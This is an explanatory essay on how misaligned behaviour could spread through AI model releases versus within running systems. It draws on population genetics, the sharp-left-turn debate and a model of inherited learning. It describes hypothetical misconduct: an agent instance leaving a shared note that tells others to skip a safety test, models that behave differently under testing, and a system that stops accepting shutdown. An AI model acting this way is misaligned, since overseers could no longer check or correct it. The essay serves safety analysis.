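# Selection between AI model versions and selection inside running AI systems: how the shift changes the risk of misalignment

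## The two loops and what sets the speed of spread

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly change a system by replacing it. They train a new version, test it, decide whether to release it, and begin work on the next. A system that learns during use and passes on what it learns can also change while it is running. New behaviours can then appear, displace older ones and reach other running copies within hours, without anyone deciding to release them. Both routes involve selection, which is any process that makes some variants of a behaviour more common than others, whether through a person's choices, a reward signal or the environment. A variant is misaligned if it pursues something that the developers and users did not intend. How far and how fast a misaligned variant spreads depends a good deal on whether it spreads through new versions or within running systems.

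The outer loop is change between versions. The inner loop is change inside a running system, through that system's own learning and without a new release.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each unit of the network influences the units connected to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using smaller and more carefully chosen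 sets of examples, or rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, and put the system into use.

A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as the AI publication Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The developer's servers run many instances of the model, each a running copy of the same weights with its own context. The context is the text available to the model when it acts, including instructions, the messages so far and any files. Apart from some randomness in how the software picks words, two instances of one model behave differently because their contexts differ.

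An instance's context normally disappears when the session ends. The exception is persistent memory, which is text or data that the system writes in one session and reads in later ones. For example, a chatbot that greets a returning user by name has looked the name up in a separate store, and its weights have not changed.

### One round of the outer loop

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, freeze its weights, test it and release it. People then use that same version for months while the developers collect feedback, train a second version, test it and release it.

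Variation in this loop comes from the developers' choices of data, rewards and training methods, which produce different candidate weights. Selection happens during training, when the reward signal strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the developers intended it, and again afterwards, when people compare test results and choose a candidate. The developer then copies the chosen weights, unchanged, to the servers that run the product.

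The developer can reject a candidate model before any customer uses it, and customers can to some extent reject new versions too. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. A business can therefore keep using the version it knows until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic adds that changes to the surrounding software, such as its safety classifiers, still occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

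The release check consists of the tests and the human decision that come before a trained version is put into use. Stephanie Chan's *CoLLAS 2025 keynote*, a talk on systems that keep learning, lists the usual parts: fixed benchmarks, red-teaming (testers deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) and detailed reporting. The result holds until the next version because people use the same version that the testers examined.

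The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A misaligned variant that appears only in circumstances the testers never set up will pass the tests.

### One round of the inner loop

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's alternative story, nobody freezes CodeBot's weights. Programmers accept some suggestions, reject others and correct a few, and each reaction adjusts the weights of the system they are using. CodeBot's answers vary across many conversations, users' reactions select among them, and the updates build the favoured behaviour into the weights used in later conversations. After six months, the weights are no longer the ones the testers examined. No one could refuse the new version as a whole, because it never existed as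 a separate candidate. Users can reject single suggestions, but their rejections also help steer the learning.

In one thought experiment, CodeBot refuses requests for code that could be used in an attack. Some users reply that they are security professionals who need the code for authorised testing, and many of them are telling the truth. A system that learns from user satisfaction will refuse less and less, even if there is no attacker and no single user does anything wrong. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the leading models.

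The term "continual learning" is more useful if it covers any learning that happens during use and lasts beyond the session, whether through weights or persistent memory. The Initiative reserves the term for changes to weights and insists that memory is different. The difference matters for repair, because someone can delete a harmful document, but no one knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. It matters less for spread, because text can carry a behaviour from one instance to another without any change to the weights.

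Suppose many instances of a coding agent share a file of working notes. One instance adds a note recommending that the others skip a slow safety test. Tasks finished that way score better, so the note stays in the file, and later instances load it into their contexts. The notes vary, selection among them depends on task scores, and they are copied through the shared file. An operator has to find the bad note before removing it.

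*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this kind of process. Deployment-time spread occurs when a behaviour or goal passes from one running instance to others after release. Redwood Research grants that current models are in a sense stateless, since their output depends only on the current input. But instances can write things that other instances later receive as input, through shared code, the public internet, memory files or standing instructions. In the worst outcome, consistently hostile goals take hold across a deployment. Redwood Research thinks this is quite unlikely with current models, because they are still poor at stealth and long-term planning.

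Learning during use forms a loop only if what is learned is copied. In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors had a freely downloadable model edit its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, as The Rio Times reports in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But each session started from the original weights, so no gain built on an earlier one.

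### Other uses of "inner" and "outer"

Researchers also use the terms "inner loop" and "outer loop" in meta-learning, which trains a system to learn. According to the survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), an inner algorithm learns a task and an outer algorithm improves the inner one, and both normally finish before release. The two meanings can overlap. For example, *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) describes a design whose inner loop runs while the model is in use.

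The two loops are different from inner and outer alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "outer alignment" for the match between the programmers' intention and the objective that training optimises. It uses "inner alignment" for the match between that objective and the one pursued by a "mesa-optimiser", a trained network that itself searches for high-scoring plans or outputs. Either match can fail in a system that never learns anything after release.

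### The growth rule

Population genetics supplies the arithmetic of spread, and the arithmetic does not depend on whether the thing that spreads is a gene. Let p be the share of running instances that carry a variant. Suppose that in each cycle, meaning one round of variation, selection and copying, the variant gets copied (1+s) times as often as its rivals. The new share is then

p′ = (1+s)p / (1+sp),

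the one-generation formula in *Disentangling Signatures of Selection Before and After European Colonization in Latin Americans*, a study of human genes. The share without the variant is 1−p′ = (1−p) / (1+sp), and dividing one by the other gives

p′ / (1−p′) = (1+s) × p / (1−p).

So the odds of meeting the variant are multiplied by 1+s every cycle, and by (1+s)ⁿ over n cycles. A graph of ln[p/(1−p)] against time is therefore a straight line. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* (Hastings, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) uses the slope of that line to measure how fast drug resistance spreads among malaria parasites.

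In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a variant starts in 1 of every 10,000 instances and has s = 0.5, so it gets copied 1.5 times as often as its rivals. To reach half of all instances, its odds have to grow from 1 to 9,999 up to 1 to 1. Under the rule, that takes ln(9,999) / ln(1.5) = 22.7 cycles, which is about 5.7 years at three months a cycle and about a day at one hour a cycle.

| Copying advantage s | Cycles from 1 in 10,000 to one half | At one hour a cycle | At one day a cycle | At three months a cycle |
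|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 189 | 8 days | 6 months | 47 years |
| 0.5 | 23 | 1 day | 23 days | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 13 | 13 hours | 13 days | 3.3 years |

In this table, cycle time affects the speed of spread more than the size of a variant's advantage does. A variant with a 5% advantage in a loop that turns every hour reaches a share of one half in about a week, long before a much stronger variant has completed one three-month cycle. Three months is already short for an outer loop. The research group EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, a model of how well people can keep control of AI, assumes about one major release every six months.

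Suppose the people responsible for stopping the variant need three days from its first appearance to notice it, understand it and put a fix in place. With a three-month cycle, they finish before the first round ends, while the variant is still at 1 in 10,000. With a one-hour cycle, they finish after 72 rounds, when, under the rule, only about two instances in a billion lack the variant. Response time divided by cycle time is the quantity to watch, because it gives the number of rounds in which the variant spreads unchecked.

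The variant is hard to notice early because, as Hastings and colleagues point out for drug resistance, much of the time passes at frequencies too low for a survey to detect. In the invented case, the variant needs roughly 11 of its 23 cycles just to reach 1% of instances. If each cycle took an hour, overseers would then have about 11 hours before it reached half of all instances. A fast loop can also help them, because if the fix reverses the advantage, so that the variant is copied two thirds as often as its rivals, the odds fall as quickly as they rose.

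The rule assumes that s is constant and that luck doesn't matter, and a real system may break both assumptions. Luck dominates when a variant is new. Hastings and colleagues put the chance that a single new mutation with a 5% advantage dies out at between 90% and 99%, and a misaligned note in one memory file may likewise vanish because no other instance loads it. The rule also describes only selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that selection is slow when the fitter variant starts out rare, and that learning is faster if the next generation inherits it (as human customs change faster than human genes). Nobody has a good estimate of s for misaligned behaviour. EleutherAI leaves open whether uncooperative AI systems propagate themselves better or worse than cooperative ones, and its central estimate is that neither has an advantage.

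### Slow to try, quick to distribute

The figure of 5.7 years applies to a variant that has to gain ground a little with each new version, not to the time a bad release needs to reach half of its users. Once a behaviour is in the weights of a new version, it can go from no users to nearly all of them in one step. Anthropic used to offer customers "aliases", names that always led to the newest snapshot of a given model, and its 2025 documentation, *Models overview*, put the usual delay in switching them to a new release at no more than a week.

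The outer loop is therefore slow at trying variants and fast at distributing the one that wins. Its protection is the release check, which has to catch a misaligned variant before release because much of the public may already have the variant by the time a three-day response starts. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least restore the old version, but no one can recall an open-weight model, since anybody can download its weights.

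An inner loop that updates one shared set of weights every hour would distribute a change just as widely, but without checking it first. Developers could run the check on every update, though Chan's *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* objects that current evaluation methods cost too much for continual use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also worries that the tests would become part of the experience the system learns from, and that it might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

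## Human evolution and human learning as the precedent

The worry that a fast loop could outrun the slow one that produced it comes from human history. Natural selection shifts a population's genes a little each generation, or every two to three decades in humans, while brains learn from moment to moment. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it. Humans pass on part of what they learn through imitation, teaching and eventually writing, and later generations build on this accumulated learning, or culture. According to Steven Byrnes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), humans have basically the same brains as they did 100,000 years ago, but they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

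Their behaviour changed as well. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, or success at getting copies of one's genes into later generations, through one's own children or through relatives. People now use contraception, and hardly anyone plans a life around spreading genes. So human history seems to show two risks, that capability can jump and that a creature's aims can drift away from what it was selected for. These need separate evidence, since either could happen in a system without the other.

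### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares used the human case to predict a "sharp left turn" in AI. His argument has four premises.

1. Some AI system will eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific training for its most skilled feats.
2. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so systems that improve far enough tend to arrive at general ability.
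3. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers prefer.
4. A very capable system with other goals has reasons to get round restrictions such as a shutdown command, because a system that is off can't pursue anything.

Soares concludes that an AI system's capabilities will increase sharply at some point, and that its alignment, which had looked sound until then, will fail at the same time.

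He uses humans as evidence for both halves of his argument. They pulled sharply ahead of other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo carried. And when they became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal. Their ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which at the time produced descendants. Modern humans still have those appetites, but they invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

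Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems pursue goals that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes far more capable. In its new circumstances, it still applies what it learned about avoiding errors of reasoning, but it is no longer willing to accept shutdown.

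Soares's argument depends more on generality than on speed. It doesn't require the AI to redesign itself, since humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. He mentioned the reply that culture explains the human jump and that nothing inside an existing culture could repeat it, but he declined to argue the point. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he did not specify the thresholds.

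### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), also published as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, developed the reply that Soares had passed over into a full argument. Pope reads the sharp left turn as a claim about speed. Evolution produced brains, which learn much faster than evolution does, and the claim is that training will likewise produce something inside an AI system that gains capabilities faster than training can add them.

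Pope thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause specific to evolution. The animals of one generation take billions of learning steps, but their learning is lost when they die, and natural selection then takes a single small step. However well individuals learned, the species kept almost none of it. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned, so learning began to accumulate across generations.

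Pope puts rough numbers on this. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation.

He then assumes that only 1 part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting culture. That leaves about 126,000 updates for each step of natural selection, so he estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

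The estimated factor is proportional to the share that culture keeps. If culture kept one part in a million, the factor would be about 1,000. The calculation also assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one round of selection across a whole species. Pope finds this reasonable because the brain is probably the better learner, but the assumption would be hard to check. His estimate makes a jump believable, but it doesn't establish how large the jump was.

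Pope also draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals, many of which learn from their elders. Animals passed on some learning long before humans existed, yet only humans advanced so rapidly. If the trigger was something rarer, such as symbolic language, Pope has explained why the jump was large but not why it began.

Pope also argues that AI developers work differently from evolution. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. To copy evolution, they would have to start millions of learners from scratch, let each take billions of steps, make one small adjustment to the design and delete the learners. He doubts that OpenAI used as much computing power to tune the design of GPT-4, its 2023 model, as it used for the final training run.

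He concedes that developers start each new model from scratch. But each leading model uses several times more computing than the last, so reusing the earlier runs would save little. If every model used ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together would have used about 11% as much as the newest.

To repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

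- deliberately build a learner inside the system whose own training signal makes no mention of human values
- give that learner billions of times more optimising power than the process that shapes it
- let it run with no supervision, limits or interventions

He compares this to fitting landmines as hubcaps. He thinks that if we understand why human capabilities grew so quickly, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts.

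Pope accepts that AI capability could rise very rapidly if AI systems took over AI research or sought out and refined their own training data. He expects AI-run research to leave alignment mostly intact. In support, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and says he expects no catastrophic clash between any technique and any advance. He urges people to test this forecast.

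He considers the data route riskier, because models get their values largely from their data and strange feedback loops could shift those values away from human ones. He also admits this route looks more like culture. He still calls the risk manageable, partly because he expects an AI to hit limits unless it gathers new data from the world.

### Byrnes's three criteria

Byrnes had attacked the evolution analogy from another side two years earlier, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities of the human kind. Byrnes says the analogy holds only if all three of these are true:

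- People run an automated search, such as training, and the search finds an algorithm.
- The search does the real design work, so that people look at the result and can't tell how it works.
- The algorithm is intelligent by itself, and the search need not be running when it answers a question.

(He calls the search the "outer" algorithm and its product the "inner" one, a different use of the words from the outer and inner loops.) Human brains meet all three criteria. A person can work out the answer to a hard question without waiting for generations of further evolution.

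Byrnes expected AGI to fail at least one of them. Automated search is good at finding algorithms that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but are fairly simple in principle, so people invent them. He therefore prefers an analogy in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the human genome, and the training of a model corresponds to a human lifetime of learning.

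The inner loop is one of the cases that fail the test. Byrnes calls it "intelligence via online learning", meaning that the system learns from each new piece of data as it arrives, both in training and in use. If such a system works on a question for ten minutes, what it learns in the first five changes how it thinks in the last five. The search is still running, so the third criterion isn't met and the evolution analogy fails. But Byrnes thinks AGI may well look like this, and he expects hard alignment problems in either case. Anyone who rejects the evolution analogy for his reasons still has to worry about the inner loop, for which a person's lifetime of learning is the closer precedent.

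### The dispute over what the human case proves

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and drew several long replies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), objected to the three conditions. He questioned whether the inner learner must be built deliberately, since an accidental one would do as much harm, and whether it must have billions of times more power, since being better at the relevant tasks should be enough. He also thought that an AI seeking out training data closely resembles people preparing lessons for their children, which is the mechanism Pope credits with the jump in human capabilities.

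Pope replied that he had described what it would take to repeat the human case by the same mechanism, not every way AI could go wrong. In his answer to the *Response*, he rated the similarity to human culture of the two routes he had granted as low for AI research and moderate for data refinement. He added that a rapid rise in capability isn't a sharp left turn unless existing alignment also breaks.

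The two men also disagreed about whether the human jump is evidence at all. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds of a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that some general tendency makes capable learners take sharp turns:

new odds = old odds × P(human jump | general tendency) / P(human jump | no general tendency).

On Pope's account, Soares takes the upper probability to be close to 1 and the lower close to 0, which would make the human jump strong evidence. Pope thinks the lower probability is also close to 1, because evolution wasted learning in a way that would have produced the jump anyway. The ratio would then be about 1, and the jump would leave the odds unchanged.

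Mowshowitz answered that if humans had advanced steadily over millions of years and had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have taken this as good news about AI, so the opposite must count as bad news. His logic is right, but the evidence may be very weak. If the human jump had a probability of 1 under the pessimistic view of AI and 0.99 under the optimistic view, it multiplies the odds of the pessimistic view by only 1.01. The disagreement depends on how well Pope has explained the jump, and the weak part of his explanation is how the jump began.

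Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thought Pope had missed something. He wrote in a comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data from outside. He called this autonomous learning and proposed it as another route to a rapid rise in capabilities. Another commenter doubted that autonomous learning was special, since developers would choose whichever training method was most efficient, and saw no reason to expect bigger leaps from it than from other methods.

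Pope's own answer was that a system can teach itself only where it can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. It produces many attempts, trains on those that do better on some test, and repeats. In chess, and in mathematics with software that checks proofs, the test is close to perfect and the system can improve a great deal. In most fields, test scores eventually stop reflecting real quality, and the gains end.

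In 2025 Byrnes divided open-ended progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that new ideas build on old ones. He thought Pope had dealt mainly with how ideas get passed on. Byrnes judged that January that no public model had all three to any significant degree, but warned that this judgment could soon be out of date. He expected the change to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years.

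### If running systems pass on what they learn

Pope's argument is about training, and it is a good one there because a model keeps what it learns in training. When a model is in use, its many instances start from the same place, learn separately from users' corrections or their own failed attempts, and lose most of what they learned when their sessions end. This is much closer to Pope's description of animals before culture than training is.

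| Arrangement | What outlasts the session | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights, no memory | Nothing | No other session |
| Private persistent memory | Stored text | Later sessions with the same user |
| Shared persistent memory | Stored text | Every instance that reads the store |
| Shared weight updates | Changed weights | Every instance that runs them |

Shared memory and shared weight updates would both let AI instances pass on what they learn, as culture did for humans. They would also fall under the exception Pope considers riskier. He worried about training future models on the outputs of current ones, and a shared store of notes puts one instance's output into another's context without training a new model.

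Capability would not necessarily jump as it did in humans. The human jump required both a huge amount of learning that was being lost and a way to pass it on. Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the process meant to shape it. A simple count of notes could easily reach that ratio. If 10,000 instances each wrote one note a minute, they would write 1.3 billion notes in a three-month release cycle. But many of those notes would be trivial or repetitive, and they would add to a model already trained on an enormous body of text. The useful quantity is the amount of valuable learning now lost when sessions end, which a count of notes doesn't measure.

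Whether a system stores what it learns in memory or in its weights may matter here too. Byrnes thinks a model can learn far less in context than through changes to its weights. In the discussion under Pope's essay, he compared learning in context to a ten-minute chemistry lesson, which cannot give anyone a deep understanding of the subject. The reply was that developers can usually train a model on what it worked out in context without much trouble, so the limit may not last. If Byrnes is right, shared notes alone are unlikely to produce a large jump in capability.

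Much less is needed for a misaligned behaviour to spread than for capability to keep rising. The behaviour only has to be copied more often than its rivals, while capability keeps rising only if selection repeatedly favours true or useful ideas in fields where nobody has a reliable test. For example, a note that recommends skipping a safety check can spread without the system becoming any more capable.

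### Whether values would change

Pope separately argues that differences in values between a person in ancient Africa and a person in a modern city are no evidence that a trained AI will pursue something else in new circumstances. Brains keep learning throughout life, so these two people are learners who had different experiences. Pope therefore rejects the description, which people often give, of humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and that then misbehaved in another.

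This is reassuring about a model with frozen weights, but closer to a warning about a system that learns in use. If values depend on what a learner experiences, then such a system's values depend on what it experiences after release. Mowshowitz similarly objected that an outcome so sensitive to the details of training was no comfort. Pope replied that alignment has to come from the training data and conditions, which programmers set. In an inner loop, programmers set only part of them, and users and other instances supply much of the rest.

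How much guidance a learner gets also matters. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI, an optimist argues that natural selection gave sparse feedback, based only on which genes survived, and so left room for many different appetites that happened to work. By contrast, the optimist says, developers can specify the output they want in billions of examples, which leaves much less room. The optimist adds that people have bred loyal dogs. The pessimist replies that farmers who select the hens that lay the most eggs in a shared coop can end up with bullies that stop their neighbours from laying. An inner loop that learns from task scores or a user's approval is more like selecting hens by their egg count than like training on billions of examples.

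Writers also disagree about whether human aims have drifted as far as Soares thinks. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace argue that evolution did fairly well, because people still have children and haven't died out. Pope and Beren Millidge argue that alignment should generalize further than capability, since it is easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Byrnes gives himself as an example, since he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. He accepts that a robust motive could guide an AI through many new situations, but doubts that the motive would survive if the AI kept changing its own ideas and options.

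He replaces evolution with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans. She wants them to have high genetic fitness, but she can't install that as a goal, so she gives them hunger, pain, curiosity and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and they do well. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress hunger. Some people dislike the drives she gave them and alter those drives. People have also changed their surroundings, so drives she designed for ancient Africa now lead to new behaviour. An AI system that keeps learning and acting could likewise move far from the conditions under which its developers tested it.

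Byrnes admits that developers have an advantage over Ev. They can watch a system and correct it while it runs, whereas Ev stayed away for the whole 100,000 years, or about 5,000 generations. How much this helps depends partly on how many rounds the loop completes between checks. Mowshowitz claims, without giving figures, that reproduction constrained human culture more when culture changed slowly. Communities that discouraged having children, such as monasteries, stayed small. Now that culture changes quickly within a lifetime, he thinks far more people live in ways that leave few descendants.

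## A mathematical comparison of selection, inherited learning and self-directed search

Nobody can rerun human history to see how much of the jump in capability came from learning and how much from passing on what people had learned. In a mathematical model, though, a researcher can switch the inheritance of learning on and off and count the generations. Lo and Zhao do this in a November 2026 draft, and they add a case in which the learner searches for improvements and decides how hard to search.

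### Learning with and without inheritance

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, so a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring. Biologists have given up the theory, but people still use "Lamarckian" for any process in which descendants receive what their parents acquired.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed that learning can speed up evolution even when parents pass none of it on. They simulated organisms with a small neural network that was useful only if all 20 of its possible connections were set correctly. Each connection had one gene, which fixed the connection as present or absent, or left it open for learning to set. During its life, an organism tried random settings for its open connections and stopped if it found the right combination.

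Evolution without learning has to find one combination among about a million (2²⁰), and an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With learning, an organism whose genes get ten connections right and leave the other ten open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each attempt. Organisms that start closer to the answer are more likely to find it, so they leave more offspring on average and the correct genes spread. In the simulation, the learners found the good network after far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the simulation, attributes the effect to learning giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

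Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case, and they accepted that the effect matters little where evolution could improve step by step without it. They also explained why Lamarckian inheritance would be hard for an organism. To write a learned skill into its genes, the organism would have to work out which genetic changes would reproduce that skill after development and learning.

Software can avoid this problem by copying a memory file or a set of weights directly. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that computer-based organisms would keep their genetic material in a readable form that is easy to modify. At first people would modify it for commercial reasons, much as they redesign cars. Later the organisms might take over and choose changes for their own offspring. In this version of the giraffe story, the giraffe realises that longer necks would be useful and does the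 genetic engineering itself. They expected such evolution to be extremely fast, because descendants would receive acquired traits directly and design would replace random guessing. They compared this speed-up with the one that human culture brought. Lo and Zhao's model is an attempt to calculate the speed-up that Farmer and Belin predicted.

### Two lineages in a changed environment

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions, a and b. The environment then favours one of them, the same one for everybody. With probability p it favours a, in which case everyone who chose a has m offspring and everyone who chose b has none. Otherwise it favours b, and the outcomes are reversed.

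A lineage is a group of individuals that inherit the same behaviour, which is a single number f, the share of them that choose a. If f is 1, the whole lineage dies the first time the environment favours b. A lineage that divides its members between the actions always has survivors. Its size multiplies by mf in a generation that favours a, and by m(1−f) in a generation that favours b. Because growth compounds, the long-run winner is the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth,

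ln m + p ln f + (1−p) ln(1−f),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This expression is largest when f = p. If the environment favours a 60% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 60% of the members choose a.

Any other behaviour loses some growth. Lo and Zhao call the loss growth regret, and it equals

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−f)).

This formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each action, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between how often the action succeeds and how often the lineage chooses it, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by how often its action succeeds. The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. A gambler who spreads bets according to the wrong probabilities loses long-run growth in the same way. Close to the optimum, regret rises with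 the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the regret.

Now suppose the environment changes permanently, and the probability that it favours a goes from p_old to p_new. In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Almost all individuals belong to a maladapted lineage that still has f = 0.4, but 1 individual in 10,000 belongs to an adapted lineage that already has f = 0.6. The population's regret depends only on its average behaviour, so regret can fall either because the adapted lineage becomes a larger share of the population or because the maladapted lineage changes its behaviour.

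The adapted lineage's advantage is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment,

Δ = p_new ln(p_new/p_old) + (1−p_new) ln((1−p_new)/(1−p_old)).

In the example Δ is 0.081, which means that the adapted lineage grows about 8% faster per generation in the long run.

### Three ways to adapt

Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, the two lineages' shares of the population change but their behaviour does not. In the long run, regret then falls at the rate 2Δ, so it is multiplied by e^(−2Δ) per generation on average. The factor of 2 arises because regret depends on the square of the error.

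Lamarckian evolution adds inherited learning. In each generation, the maladapted lineage closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and p_new, and its offspring start from the improved behaviour. λ reflects both how much individuals learn and how much of that learning they pass on. After t generations, (1−λ)ᵗ of the gap remains, so regret falls at the rate −2 ln(1−λ).

In agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage also searches by producing n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, drawn uniformly between 0 and ρ, where ρ is at most 1 and is smaller for harder problems. An evaluator picks the variant closest to p_new, and learning then closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap. If U* is the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, one generation multiplies the gap by (1−λ)(1−ρU*). Regret then falls at the rate −2 ln(1−λ)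 + 2Gₙ(ρ), where Gₙ(ρ) is the average value of −ln(1−ρU*).

Lo and Zhao simulated the example 200,000 times with λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and one variant per generation.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone (Darwinian) | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Inherited learning (Lamarckian) | −2 ln(1−λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Inherited learning and search (agent-directed) | −2 ln(1−λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) | 0.824 | 6.2 |

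Search always adds something to learning in this model, but learning beats selection in the long run only if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ),

which is the same as saying that −2 ln(1−λ) is larger than 2Δ. In the example λ has to exceed 0.078, so 0.1 clears the bar narrowly. With λ = 0.01, inherited learning takes 223 generations, longer than the 145 that selection needs with no learning at all. Selection works on differences between lineages, and slow learning gradually removes the difference before the adapted lineage can take over. The population then depends on the slow learning to close the rest of the gap.

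The drop from 22 generations to 6.2 is weak evidence for the value of search, because with one variant per generation the evaluator has nothing to choose between. The variant closes a quarter of the gap on average because Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the target, so this "search" works like additional learning. Choosing among variants helps much less in the example. Five variants per generation reduce the time to 4.1 generations, and twenty reduce it to about 3.7.

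How much a system gains from more variants depends on the problem. If one variant can close the whole gap (ρ = 1), Gₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which keeps growing, but only about as fast as ln n. If a variant can close at most half the gap (ρ = 0.5), no number of variants can raise Gₙ above about 0.69. An agent that cares only about speed will still produce as many variants as it can, while one that also counts the resources used will stop early. When λ is 0.1 and each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of a round of learning, the agent uses the fewest resources with nine variants for ρ = 1, five for ρ = 0.5 and three for ρ = 0.2.

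### Why a rare variant takes so long to win

In the example, the long-run rates of selection and inherited learning are fairly close, at 0.162 and 0.211, but selection takes more than six times as many generations. Almost all of the extra generations are needed because the adapted lineage is rare at the start.

A hand calculation reproduces the figure of 145 generations. A generation that favours a multiplies the odds of belonging to the adapted lineage by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A generation that favours b multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, which cancels one good generation. To grow from 1 in 10,000 to half of the population, the lineage needs 23 more good generations than bad ones. A variant with a steady 1.5-fold copying advantage likewise needs 23 cycles under the simple growth rule. But with 60% good generations and 40% bad ones, the lineage gains a net lead of only one good generation in every five,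 so it takes about 115 generations to reach half. It then needs a further lead of six, or 30 more generations, to bring regret down to 1%.

Lo and Zhao call the delay caused by rarity the seed penalty. When the starting share q₀ is very small, the expected time grows like ln(1/q₀)/Δ. In the example, making the adapted lineage ten times rarer adds about 28 generations. If nobody has the adapted behaviour at the start, it never appears, because the model has no mutation.

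Inherited learning works even if no one has the right behaviour at the start (q₀ = 0). All members of the maladapted lineage move towards it together, closing 10% of the remaining gap each generation. After 22 generations, about a tenth of the gap is left. Because regret is proportional to the square of the gap, about 1% of the regret is left.

This affects how people might notice an unwanted change in an AI system. If selection is spreading a rare variant, a few instances behave differently from the rest for a long time, and overseers can look for them. If all instances learn from the same signal, they drift together, so overseers have to compare the system with its earlier behaviour. Shared weight updates are close to this second case. A note that one instance leaves in a shared file combines the two cases, because it starts with one instance but can reach many others as soon as they read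 it.

### From generations to hours

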